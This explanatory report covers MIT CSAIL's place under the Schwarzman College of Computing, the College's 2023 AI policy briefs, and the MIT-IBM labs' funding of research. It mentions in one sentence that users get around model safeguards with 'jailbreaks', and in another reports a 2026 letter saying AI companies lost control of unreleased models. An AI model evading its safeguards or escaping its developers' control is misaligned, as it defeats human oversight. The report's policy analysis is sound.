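# MIT CSAIL's ties to the Schwarzman College of Computing, the MIT-IBM lab and corporate sponsors

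## What is CSAIL, and how does it answer to the Schwarzman College of Computing?

The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) is the largest research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's catalogue entry *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* describes its work on artificial intelligence, on computer systems such as chips, compilers and networks, and on the theory of computation, including cryptography. A few of CSAIL's groups study how to make AI systems safe. Since the start of 2020, CSAIL has been part of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing ("the College"), which MIT set up to bring most of its computing research and teaching under one dean.

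CSAIL is much older than the College. According to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline*, MIT researchers began an AI project in 1959, and Project MAC followed on July 1, 1963. Project MAC developed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the launch, and the National Science Foundation later added money, so outside sponsors were funding this research more than half a century before the College existed. The work grew into two laboratories, one for computer science and one for AI, which MIT merged on July 1, 2003 into a single laboratory of more than 600 people.

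### The safety groups

CSAIL is a collection of research groups, each led by a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a funded project's money and results. Most are professors whose jobs are in a department, usually Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS).

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor in EECS, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. On his page, he describes alignment as getting AI systems to act in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. The group examines the internals of AI models, trains models on human feedback and designs institutions to oversee them. In 2025 the group and outside collaborators published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, about models whose parameters anyone can download. In another 2025 paper, the group traced the abuse of video deepfakes to choices companies had made.

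Antonio Torralba and Jacob Andreas, both EECS professors, work on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs. In 2024 they and their colleagues presented MAIA, an AI agent that runs experiments on vision models, for example to find out which images make an artificial neuron respond. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 paper by Andreas, Belinda Li and Zifan Carl Guo, reports that language models learned one of two internal procedures for a task much like following a ball under shuffled cups.

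Aleksander Madry studies robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are altered, unusual or hostile. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), a biography in the records of the US Congress, lists him in March 2023 as Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing and director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He then went to OpenAI to lead its preparedness team, which assesses the dangers of the company's models. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reports that chief executive Sam Altman later moved him to a different research project. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI* reports that he has since left to start a venture on the economic effects of AI. It is unclear what position he holds now and whether he will lead robustness research at CSAIL again.

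Research scientist Neil Thompson directs FutureTech, a group that studies the causes and effects of progress in computing. Its main contribution to safety is the AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects risks described in other people's frameworks and sorts them by cause and subject. The first version, in August 2024, held more than 700 risks, and by 2025 the group had expanded it to more than 1,600.

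These groups have no department of their own inside the laboratory. MIT CSAIL places Hadfield-Menell in a "community of research" called Embodied Intelligence, where alignment is one of many interests. The community's stated goal is to understand intelligent behaviour in the physical world by studying people and building robots.

### Why MIT created the College

MIT announced the College in October 2018 as part of a $1 billion commitment to computing and AI. Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, gave $350 million of that, and MIT named the College after him. MIT promised 50 new faculty posts, half of them shared with departments elsewhere in the university.

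MIT created the Schwarzman College of Computing partly because far more students wanted to study computing than MIT could teach, and because professors in dozens of departments were using computing with little coordination. The College's *Organizational Structure* (2020), the plan for how it would run, lists three jobs: to support computer science and AI as fields, to connect them with other disciplines, and to lead on the "social and ethical responsibilities of computing". The third is the closest the founding mission comes to AI safety, though it also covers much else, from teaching undergraduates to advising governments.

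Some people at MIT objected to Schwarzman as a donor. He had chaired a business advisory forum for President Donald Trump, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had committed $20 billion to a Blackstone infrastructure fund. MIT announced the gift less than two weeks after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. In February 2019, as the College prepared a launch celebration, critics published an open letter in the student newspaper. They thought Schwarzman and one of the invited speakers, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, were a poor fit for a college with ethics in its mission. MIT kept the gift and the name, and Kissinger spoke at the celebration on February 28.

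The quarrel was much more about whose reputation MIT was willing to improve than about who would control research. A single large gift probably gives less control than a research contract that comes up for renewal, because the donor has little left to withhold once the money has arrived.

The college's dean also had company ties. A week before the celebration, MIT gave the post to Daniel Huttenlocher, the founding dean of Cornell Tech in New York. The Tech's *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean* (2019) reported that at the time he sat on the boards of Amazon and the glassmaker Corning and chaired the board of the MacArthur Foundation. An MIT-Amazon research hub now falls under the same dean. That is a conflict of interest to declare and manage, but it is not evidence that Amazon has shaped what CSAIL studies.

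### The 2020 plan and the line of command today

MIT put the organisational plan into effect in January 2020, after sending three drafts to progressively larger groups, from deans and councils to the whole faculty. Under the plan, CSAIL's director reports to the dean of the College. Day to day, a deputy dean of research oversaw CSAIL and the other laboratories, and a deputy dean of academics oversaw departments and degree programmes.

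Daniela Rus, a roboticist and CSAIL's director, was also the first deputy dean of research. She therefore handled the day-to-day supervision of the laboratory she ran, and independent oversight began one level up, with Huttenlocher. MIT's planners had written that they would monitor the arrangement carefully to make sure that one person could do justice both to the laboratory and to research across MIT. They had also combined two roles on the academic side, where Asu Ozdaglar was both deputy dean and head of EECS. They justified that combination as a way to reduce layers of administration and make coordination easier.

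The College now labels the plan a historical document and says that actual procedures have superseded it, but CSAIL's place has changed little. MIT's current organisation chart puts the laboratory directly under the College's dean. The head of EECS, by contrast, reports to the deans of both the College and the School of Engineering.

MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Leadership and Administration* lists Huttenlocher as dean and Ozdaglar as the only deputy dean, with no deputy dean of research. Gordon and Shipps (2026), in *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*, confirmed in July that Rus is still CSAIL's director, but sources disagree on whether she is also still deputy dean of research. *Daniela Rus*, a profile from the business school INSEAD, puts that post in the past tense, while MIT EECS still gives her the title. The College's own list is the better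 guide to its officers, so most likely the post has lapsed and Rus now deals with the dean directly.

Huttenlocher answers to the provost, MIT's chief academic and budget officer, who directs the academic deans. Anantha Chandrakasan was appointed provost in 2025. The Tech (2025) noted that he had launched the company-funded MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab while dean of engineering. That lab's successor is now also under the College's dean. CSAIL's director also writes a report to MIT's president each year. In *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2025*, Rus (2025) covered the laboratory's growth, its work with industry and its sponsored research.

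### What the College controls

The College has the most power over who becomes a professor, while CSAIL has very little because it can't appoint faculty. A professor who joins the laboratory must already hold a full appointment in an academic unit such as EECS. In early 2020, about 60% of CSAIL's principal investigators were EECS faculty, and the rest were professors from other departments or research scientists like Thompson.

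A professor's appointment determines which body reviews them for promotion. The 2020 plan divided EECS into three overlapping parts: electrical engineering, computer science, and artificial intelligence and decision-making. Computer scientists hired after September 1, 2019 go before a promotions committee of the College, and electrical engineers go before the School of Engineering's council. For professors in the AI group, MIT decides when hiring them which of the two bodies will review them. Hadfield-Menell belongs to the AI group, so his promotion has depended on one of these two bodies.

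The planners proposed a College committee made up of the dean, the deputy dean of academics, the heads of the units that appoint faculty and five members from MIT's schools. Neither CSAIL's director nor the deputy dean of research had a seat. CSAIL's leaders can presumably give their opinions, but the plan gave them no vote on whether a safety researcher gets tenure.

The College's dean also has a say in filling the 25 shared posts, which join a department to a unit of the College. MIT fills them in clusters of four or five around a chosen subject. Departments and schools propose the subjects, a council of the College's leaders reviews the proposals, and the academic deans and the provost choose among them. The College's dean and the dean of the school concerned must then approve each search and each offer. The College could directly enlarge the field of AI safety at MIT through a cluster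 on the subject, but the addition would be small, since all 25 posts together added only about 2% to a faculty of more than 1,000.

The College has much less power over research topics. The plan includes no step where the dean approves or rejects a research project. Like the College's other units, CSAIL chooses its own members, and the dean is responsible for keeping the College broad overall, creating new units if necessary. CSAIL itself carried out the reorganisation of 2019 and 2020 that sorted its investigators into the present communities of research. Within those limits, the investigators choose what to work on.

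Principal investigators at CSAIL also have to raise money for their research. They normally carry out at least half of their sponsored research there, meaning research that an agency, company or foundation pays for under an agreement naming the project and its terms. The College raises funds too, and employs an assistant dean for development and a manager for corporate programmes, but the plan did not make it responsible for funding CSAIL's projects. Under the plan, the College would help mainly at the beginning of a career, when it, the department, the school and the laboratory might all contribute to the start-up funds of a professor in a shared post.

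The College matters most to a safety group when a researcher is hired or comes up for tenure. In the years between, a sponsor who declines to renew a grant can change the group's work more than the dean can.

### CSAIL and the College's ethics programme

The College has one programme that overlaps with safety, Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), which covers teaching and research on the effects of computing. Two associate deans lead it, originally one from engineering and one from the humanities. They report directly to the dean because their work covers both research and teaching. They are currently Brian Hedden, a philosopher who also holds a post in EECS, and Nikos Trichakis, a professor of management.

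In its 2020 plan, MIT said it expected CSAIL to "work closely" with SERC on research, and SERC to draw on the Internet Policy Research Initiative, a group inside CSAIL, for its policy work. The plan set no budget or target for joint projects. Its table of what each unit would contribute listed social and ethical questions as a secondary concern for the research laboratories.

They also said explicitly that SERC would act as "an advisor or consultant rather than an enforcer". They were contrasting it with an institutional review board, which must approve a study on human subjects before it can begin. SERC has no such veto. If its staff thought a CSAIL project was dangerous, they could say so, but the investigator could carry on. There is a reasonable case for this design, since researchers may talk more openly to a colleague who can't stop their work, but it leaves the College with no safety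 check of its own on what CSAIL builds.

SERC's first two pilots were a series of published case studies for teaching and a network of working groups where researchers could consult one another. Neither was a joint research programme with CSAIL. The College's clearest success in connecting CSAIL with the humanities is also in teaching. Armando Solar-Lezama, a CSAIL principal investigator, and the philosopher Brad Skow teach the class Ethics of Computing, in which Solar-Lezama presents the alignment problem by asking students how anyone can be sure that a machine will do what people want and nothing else. But the class runs through Common Ground, the College's programme for shared computing courses, and it is weak evidence for the research partnership that MIT expected in 2020.

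## What did the College's 2023 AI policy briefs propose, and what was CSAIL's part in them?

In late 2023 the College and MIT's Washington office published four short papers for US policymakers on how the country should govern AI. On the *AI Policy Briefs* web page, which lists the papers, the College describes its goal as a "technically informed discussion" of how to make AI safe while letting the technology thrive. The main paper, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, 2023), argues that existing agencies and courts should deal with most uses of AI, and that the federal government should consider a new regulator only for uses they can't reach. Dan Huttenlocher and Asu Ozdaglar are the College's dean and deputy dean, and David Goldston was director of the Washington office. They circulated a draft on September 26 and dated the final version November 28.

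The three took advice from an ad hoc committee of 13 people, most of them economists, social scientists and management professors. Four members work in CSAIL: Jacob Andreas, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Antonio Torralba and Yoon Kim. Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell also wrote a companion paper, *Large Language Models* (2023), which explains the risks of the technology behind chatbots and suggests rules for it. The briefs list all four under their department, EECS, and CSAIL did not publish any of the papers.

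### The main proposal, step by step

Huttenlocher and colleagues start from two objectives: keeping the United States ahead in AI, for the sake of its economy and security, and spreading the benefits of AI widely. In their view, the second means giving priority to security, privacy, safety, shared prosperity and democratic values. By safety they mean reducing the risks of deploying AI, "particularly in already regulated areas such as health, law and finance". That is narrower than the alignment problem Hadfield-Menell's group studies, which can arise in any setting, regulated or not.

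The briefs' basic rule is that a law regulating an activity done without AI should also apply when people use AI to do it, and the same agency should enforce it. The rule would also cover governments' use of AI, including by police and courts. The briefs contrast this approach with that of the European Union, which was writing new law specifically for AI. They acknowledge that laws based on intent will cause problems, since AI has no intentions, although the people who build and use it may. They also accept stricter rules for things that AI makes far easier, such as mass surveillance and deepfakes.

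An agency can't apply its rules unless it knows what a system is for, so providers would have to state the system's intended purpose before deploying it. Regulators or the courts could work out how detailed that statement must be. The brief cites some advantage in leaving this to the courts, because the law could then adapt as AI changes, but only if customers can make real demands on providers.

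Many AI products run on top of another company's AI system, an arrangement called a "stack." Under the proposals, the company selling the finished product and the customer using it would bear most of the responsibility for how it works. The maker of a component would share that responsibility if the component didn't perform as promised. Users would be at fault if they plainly misused a product, a situation described as a "fork in the toaster." In most cases, though, the provider would have to prove that the user should have known better and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse.

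Audits would test whether systems behave as their providers claim. An audit before release can catch faults early, but the test data may be quite different from the data the system handles in use. An audit after release may require access to confidential records. The authors warn that people can easily manipulate audits to hide or invent problems, so they want public standards. These could come from a nonprofit like the one that oversees company auditors, or from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The authors leave open who should carry out the audits, and at one point name the provider as one candidate.

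The government might need a new agency for whatever is left over, with a scope "as narrow as possible". A self-regulatory organisation could do much of the detailed work. The proposed model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under federal supervision.

### A medical product under these rules

Suppose a start-up sells hospitals a tool that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes and runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still regulate the tool, as it does other medical products. The start-up would have to state the tool's purpose, such as helping doctors diagnose adults, and might have to pass an audit before selling it. If the tool missed a disease because of the start-up's own design, the start-up would be mainly responsible. If the underlying model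 read the notes less accurately than its developer had guaranteed, the developer would share the blame. If a doctor used the tool on infants despite a prominent warning, the start-up would probably still be responsible if it could easily have made the tool reject young patients' records.

This works much better if the developer has given a guarantee. Huttenlocher and colleagues advise companies like the start-up to ask for one, but concede that this assumes a legal system in which customers can demand and enforce such terms. Kim and colleagues observe that developers of general-purpose models make few promises or none, and a small company has little leverage to get more. As a partial remedy, the main brief suggests that legislators or courts could make developers liable for harmful uses they should have foreseen, even without a contractual guarantee.

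### What the CSAIL researchers wrote

Kim and colleagues explain why language models are hard to regulate. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its own provider can't list them all, and its abilities can change after release, as when OpenAI added image and voice processing to GPT-4. People tend to trust fluent text, which is risky in medicine or law, where they may not be able to spot a mistake. A small change in a question can also produce a very different answer, and users can get around a model's safeguards with specially designed inputs called "jailbreaks". Kim and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet give strict guarantees against such behaviour.

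They would vary the rules according to whether a model is general or specialised and how its developer releases it:

| Type of release | What outsiders can learn | What the developer can control | Main rules proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Little, perhaps not even that a model is in use | Both use and updates | Obey the field's existing laws, disclose use in regulated fields and keep copies of the models used there |
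| Hosted online | Depends on the access and information the developer gives | Less, though it can add guardrails and monitor use | Prevent predictable misuse or face liability, and report common uses |
| Downloadable | The most | Very little, since users can remove guardrails and need not install updates | Assess risks before release and accept liability for foreseeable harm |

In their summary, the CSAIL authors went further and asked for a risk assessment before release, whatever the method. They were firmer than the dean, Huttenlocher, on several points. He and his colleagues wrote that the government "could require" guardrails on general-purpose systems and that providers "might be required" to monitor how people use them. The CSAIL authors wrote that regulation *should* require guardrails on hosted models and require developers to audit and disclose the main uses.

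Their brief also sets out a research agenda, listing five safeguards that did not yet exist or did not work well enough: genuine citations for factual claims, watermarks that survive editing, complete removal of chosen information from a model, better guardrails, and models that outsiders can easily audit. Removing information and adding guardrails serve different purposes. For example, a model that moderates online comments has to recognise racial slurs, so erasing them would make it useless, but guardrails should stop it from writing them.

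The brief argued that companies were already putting serious effort into citations, because many of the largest developers also run search engines. It argued that the other four safeguards received too little investment compared with work on making models more capable, and it called for more public money. Groups like its authors' would be obvious candidates for that money, but this is a weak reason to doubt them, since researchers who work on a problem they think matters will naturally want funding for it.

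To get companies to adopt the safeguards, Kim and colleagues suggest tightening standards on a timetable announced years ahead, as the United States did with car fuel economy. They would also reward companies that adopt safeguards voluntarily, for example with lighter oversight.

The briefs' treatment of in-house models now looks the most outdated. Their example was a company filtering job applications, where laws against discrimination already apply. But an AI company using its own model for research may not be working in a regulated field, so a requirement to follow existing laws for that use would demand almost nothing of it. For general-purpose models that stay in-house, the briefs' table of rules would require only disclosure. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that AI companies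 had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for independent evaluations before companies deploy models, even internally.

The remaining two briefs came from outside CSAIL. In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) argued that companies were steering generative AI towards replacing workers and that society could choose to develop it to help them instead. Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein, Adam Berinsky and David Rand wrote about labels for AI-generated content. According to Brown, in *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*, such labels can tell people how the content was made or make it less likely to mislead them.

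### Are existing agencies enough?

The best argument for the main proposal is that new laws may take years to draft and pass, while agencies can use the powers they have now. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* makes the same case. The argument has held up well so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had still not passed a law creating broad powers over AI by June 2025. Yet the Federal Trade Commission had banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition, saying the company lacked reasonable safeguards, and the FDA had drafted guidance on AI in decisions about drugs.

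General-purpose models are harder to regulate because they don't fall within any single agency's field. The national security think tank CNAS (2023) had already argued in July 2023 that such models need dedicated guardrails on top of each sector's rules. It gave three reasons: the models develop new abilities unpredictably, are hard to make reliably safe, and are likely to spread quickly.

Huttenlocher and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that the government could make developers disclose whether they intend certain uses, such as medical advice, and install guardrails against uses they don't intend. It could also require them to pilot new systems before a wide release and watch for problems afterwards, as drug companies often must. These measures are sensible, but the brief doesn't specify which agency would impose them. A model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might break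 no rule of the FDA or a bank regulator until the damage is done. The brief's narrow new agency would have to deal with such cases, but the brief discusses it much less than the existing agencies.

Another worry about self-regulation is that the industry will write rules to suit itself. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts see this motive in technology companies' calls for regulation. When Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing agency in 2023, for example, critics feared that such an agency would make it harder for start-ups to compete. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's business interests had won out over safety in a draft bill it had circulated in Congress. The organisations that signed the letter with ARI want the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards.

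Huttenlocher answered in MIT's announcement of the briefs that the government would charter and oversee the new body, so the government would not be "handing over the keys to the store". That is a reasonable reply for brokerage, which has thousands of firms, but it is less convincing for the most advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, and suggests that with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. A self-regulatory organisation with five dominant members would struggle to punish any of them. MIT also takes research money from technology companies, so its support for self-regulation should count for a little less than a disinterested party's.

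### The bills of 2026

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would start by creating a new regulator, a step the MIT briefs left until last. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

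The main brief does not propose a power to block general-purpose models, and the closest it comes is suggesting pilots. In practice the government has already gone further. In August ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, using criteria it had not specified. A statute could at least make those criteria public.

The bills and the brief are compatible, however. A regulator for a handful of frontier developers is arguably the narrow agency that Huttenlocher and colleagues had in mind, and the FDA could keep regulating the diagnostic tool while the Commerce Department tested the model it is built on. The brief is still a good plan for applications of AI, but the bills are a better starting point for the most capable models, because an agency that acts only on particular uses may act too late.

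### Reception and later work

There is little evidence that the briefs changed US policy. A bipartisan House task force endorsed regulation by sector in December 2024, much as MIT had, but the idea was already common in Washington. Several federal agencies had issued a joint statement in April 2023, five months before MIT's first draft, on enforcing the law against bias in automated systems. The Congressional Research Service weighed existing powers against new ones in a 2025 report for Congress, the audience MIT wanted, but did not cite the briefs in any of the report's 170 footnotes.

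An official report in Japan did use the main brief. The consultancy Next Peak wrote *AI Election Risks and US AI Governance Measures* (2024) for the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The report summarised MIT's framework alongside two others and drew on all three for its own criteria for judging AI rules. It also discussed the idea of a new US agency for AI, which it called "an unpopular opinion". Two years later, all three leading bills proposed creating one.

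By May 2026 the College had added only one brief to the original four, *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI*. In it, DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues (2024) asked the federal government to fund research on AI in schools, help poorer districts buy suitable systems and support teaching about AI. Their position on audits was stricter than the main brief's, even though Goldston was an author of both. They wrote that third parties must audit AI systems for schools because developers and sellers who audit their own products have a conflict of interest.

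Some of the original authors have continued the work elsewhere. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues published new research on labels in a scientific journal, in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson considered nine policy directions, from tax reform to antitrust enforcement, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Hadfield-Menell returned to the risks of downloadable models in his group's 2025 paper on open-weight models. The College has not published a successor to the CSAIL researchers' brief, which dates from the time of GPT-4.

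## What has IBM's laboratory at MIT paid for, and what replaced it in 2026?

IBM began funding the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab ("the Watson AI Lab"), a joint laboratory with MIT, in 2017. Through it, IBM helped Jacob Andreas and Yoon Kim set up their groups at MIT. They are two of the three CSAIL researchers who wrote the College's brief on language models. In April 2026 the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab ("the Computing Research Lab") replaced the Watson AI Lab under a second ten-year agreement, which adds quantum computing. CSAIL runs neither laboratory, but its researchers have held leading posts in both.

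### The 2017 agreement

IBM announced on September 7, 2017 that it planned to invest $240 million in the laboratory over ten years. According to MIT CSAIL's *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, the money would support scientists at both IBM and MIT working on algorithms, hardware for AI, uses in industries such as health care, and AI's economic effects. Safety was not on the list, but IBM and MIT promised that the scientists would publish their work and encourage ethical uses of AI. No single company had paid for an entire laboratory at MIT before, according to Darrow's *IBM Ponies Up $240 Million For Watson Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT* (2017).

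In an interview in BusinessLIVE's *IBM to explore artificial intelligence in partnership worth over $200m with MIT* (2017), John Kelly, the executive in charge of IBM's research, said he would check whether the laboratory's breakthroughs were getting into IBM's products and improving prices, margins or market share. He expected the first commercial benefits within a year or two, and IBM planned to change the number and focus of the teams as needed. MIT would get access to IBM's large collections of data. Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering, told Darrow that researchers were free to use other companies' technology if it suited their work better.

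MIT and IBM would jointly own the intellectual property from their joint projects, and IBM had an option to buy MIT out. These terms look more generous to IBM than the ones MIT usually offers sponsors. MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research* describes the standard arrangement for software delivered under a project as a free, non-exclusive licence that the sponsor can't transfer. If IBM bought full ownership of a safety tool, such as a program that detects unreliable answers, it could presumably decide whether competitors could use it. Publication limits the damage, since a published finding about how a model works is useful to everyone, whoever owns the patents.

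The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know the price or conditions of the buyout, whether IBM ever used it, or whether IBM could delay a paper while it applied for a patent. The partners also haven't said how they divided the $240 million. The laboratory spent $9.4 million in the academic year 2020–21, of which $8.1 million was for research run through MIT's departments and laboratories (MIT, 2021). Spread evenly, IBM's commitment would have been $24 million a year. If the $9.4 million covers only MIT's side, IBM probably spent most of the rest on its own researchers and equipment.

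### How the laboratory chose its projects

MIT and IBM shared the leadership of the Watson AI Lab. Chandrakasan chaired it for MIT throughout, with Dan Huttenlocher, the College's dean, as MIT co-chair. Dario Gil was IBM's first chair, and Sriram Raghavan held the post by late 2025. The directors were Aude Oliva, a senior research scientist at CSAIL, and David Cox of IBM Research.

A project began with a proposal from researchers at MIT and IBM. Experts from both organisations reviewed it, and a steering committee discussed it. Reviewers then ranked the proposals, and the chairs made the final awards. In 2021 the committee had two members from each organisation. MIT's were Huttenlocher and Antonio Torralba, the CSAIL interpretability researcher. In its first four years the laboratory received more than 330 proposals and awarded 125 grants.

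IBM thus had a say at each stage, including the first, when an MIT researcher needed a partner at the company. Outright vetoes may have been rare, because a proposal that interested nobody at IBM was unlikely to reach the committee.

At least by the end, each award lasted a year at most. The proposal form that the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2025) issued in August 2025 set this limit and asked for milestones and deliverables, with a section on progress for teams seeking a renewal. A year is short for interpretability research, where a group may spend months finding out that a promising explanation of a model's behaviour is wrong. But Andreas's group ran projects over several years with the laboratory's support, so the short awards did not rule out longer work.

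Cox has described the partnership as closer than ordinary sponsorship. "We don't just give money to universities and hope good things happen," he said in IBM Research's *Building the future of computing, together*. IBM's staff worked next to the campus, gave students informal advice and often sat on their thesis committees.

### What other companies bought

Other companies could join the laboratory by paying into it. By 2021, seven had joined, including Samsung, Wells Fargo and the medical device maker Boston Scientific, and they had added $30 million to IBM's commitment. Each member had one to five active research projects, help from IBM's software engineers and opportunities to meet MIT students it might want to hire.

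In its annual report for 2021–22, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2022) offered members licences to selected intellectual property and the chance to "drive project direction around your use cases and data". One company wanted to automate quality inspections but would have needed hundreds of AI models, one for each product line. The laboratory's researchers found a way to adapt a model from one line to another, which cut the training data needed for the research prototype by 70%. The company had a pilot on its own site after 16 months.

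The offer to let members steer projects covered this kind of applied work, and there is no evidence that they could redirect a CSAIL group's basic research. But commercial aims were common across the laboratory. According to MIT's *Creating AI that matters* (2025), most of that year's projects were meant to contribute to products or features for IBM and the members, or to other real-world applications. The last category is broad enough to include a lot of safety research.

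### The overlap with CSAIL

The Watson AI Lab joined the College as a separate research unit in spring 2019. CSAIL professors who won its grants still worked in CSAIL, and each researcher's home department or laboratory administered the money. IBM's grants to them therefore probably passed through CSAIL's accounts, and both laboratories' totals may include some of the same money.

MIT MechE's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab seed to signal* gives the best account of how much this support meant to CSAIL's younger faculty. Andreas's first major project at MIT, on languages with little written data, came through the laboratory. He said it allowed him to set up his group and take on students. Language researchers were just then turning to large models, which need far more computing power, and IBM supplied it. Kim met his future collaborators as a postdoctoral researcher in the MIT-IBM programme before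 he joined the faculty, and called the intellectual support and computing resources "completely transformative". Justin Solomon, another CSAIL professor, said his group had developed alongside the laboratory.

These accounts come from grateful recipients in a promotional article, but the details are specific enough to believe. They also suggest how a sponsor can influence research without interfering in it. New professors choose problems, students and collaborators they may keep for a decade. Chuchu Fan, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics in a different MIT laboratory, said that her early projects with IBM "largely shaped my own research agenda".

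### The record from 2017 to 2026

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* reports that the old laboratory had more than 210 projects, involving over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers. The projects led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, which are reports of inventions that might deserve a patent. Member companies put 54 of its innovations to use. The laboratory also funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers.

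IBM Research gives a much lower figure, just over 550 papers, but that covers only "joint MIT-IBM refereed publications". Most likely, IBM counts only papers with authors from both organisations, while the larger figure includes any article that came out of a funded project. MIT's 2021 report also counted co-authored papers, and put the total at more than 130.

If that explanation is right, a little over a third of the papers had authors from both MIT and IBM. MIT researchers could then have published many of the others without an IBM co-author, which would be mild evidence of independence. The larger count may also overstate IBM's contribution, because researchers often credit several sponsors for the same paper. Neither count separates safety research from other research.

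### Safety research with IBM's support

The best-known example from CSAIL is MAIA, an AI agent that Torralba, Andreas and their colleagues built in 2024 to run experiments on vision models. They named the Watson AI Lab among their sponsors. MAIA has no obvious connection to any one IBM product, so the laboratory evidently supported some fairly basic interpretability research.

Andreas's group also worked on calibration, which means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. A doctor or lawyer using such a model could check the doubtful answers and spend less time on the others.

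David Sontag and Arvind Satyanarayan, also of CSAIL, studied when an AI system should leave a decision to a person. They and their IBM partners designed algorithms that either make a prediction or hand the case to a person. They also taught users to recognise situations where the system tends to fail, and planned to test the work on radiology data. In its annual report for 2023–24, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (2025) said the team had since written plain-language rules for when a person should take over. The team also built a simulated environment to measure how well language models help programmers.

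The laboratory's work on human values was closer to alignment as Dylan Hadfield-Menell uses the word. Seungwook Han, a student working with Pulkit Agrawal of CSAIL and Akash Srivastava of IBM, studied ways to reward language models for respecting the values and preferences of individual users. That could make a model more helpful to one person, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when people's values conflict.

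Much of the laboratory's other safety research came from MIT groups outside CSAIL. Maohao Shen, a student of Gregory Wornell in MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, helped develop a separate model that predicts when an image classifier has made a mistake. Shen later developed a general method for calibrating language models, which IBM used in building its own language models.

Navid Azizan, of the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, worked with IBM researchers to separate two reasons why a language model's answers vary: changes in wording and uncertainty about the facts. A model asked twice for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" and then "It's Canberra", which differ only in wording, whereas "Canberra" followed by "Sydney" shows uncertainty about the fact. Azizan's team looked in the model's internal layers for signs of which kind of variation was present,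 so that users would get a warning only when the facts were in doubt.

Ching-Yun (Irene) Ko, who worked with Luca Daniel of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, studied robustness. She began with methods that calculate a neural network's "certified radius", which is how far an input can be altered with a guarantee that the network's answer will stay the same. She then turned to randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and chooses the most common answer. Ko found that this technique made results less fair across classes, so a model could look robust on average while performing much worse on some classes than others. She and her colleagues also built SynBench, which uses artificial images to measure how much accuracy a vision model gives up for robustness before anyone has chosen a task for it.

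The annual report has no test results for these projects, so it is better evidence of what the laboratory was willing to fund than of how well the methods work. The laboratory funded a good deal of research on reliability, which a bank or hospital would also want from an AI product. Its reports contain much less about models that pursue the wrong goals or deceive their developers. This could have happened without IBM discouraging such projects, since it was natural for its researchers to prefer problems that its customers already had.

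### The Computing Research Lab

MIT and IBM announced the replacement on April 29, 2026. IBM Research says the new agreement runs for ten years and that about half of the projects will be on AI and half on quantum-related research, with a lot of overlap. The AI half will include work on new foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies build products on) and on ways to use AI in quantum computing.

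Oliva and Cox remain the directors, and Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher keep their posts as chair and co-chair for MIT. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, is now IBM's chair. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* names two leads for each subject:

- **AI:** Jacob Andreas of MIT and Kenney Ng of IBM
- **Algorithms:** Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT and Vasileios Kalantzis of IBM
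- **Quantum computing:** Aram Harrow of MIT and Hanhee Paik of IBM

Andreas's appointment is the most encouraging part of the change for safety research, because he has worked on interpretability and calibration and will presumably help set priorities. The partners have not said how much control the leads will have over awards.

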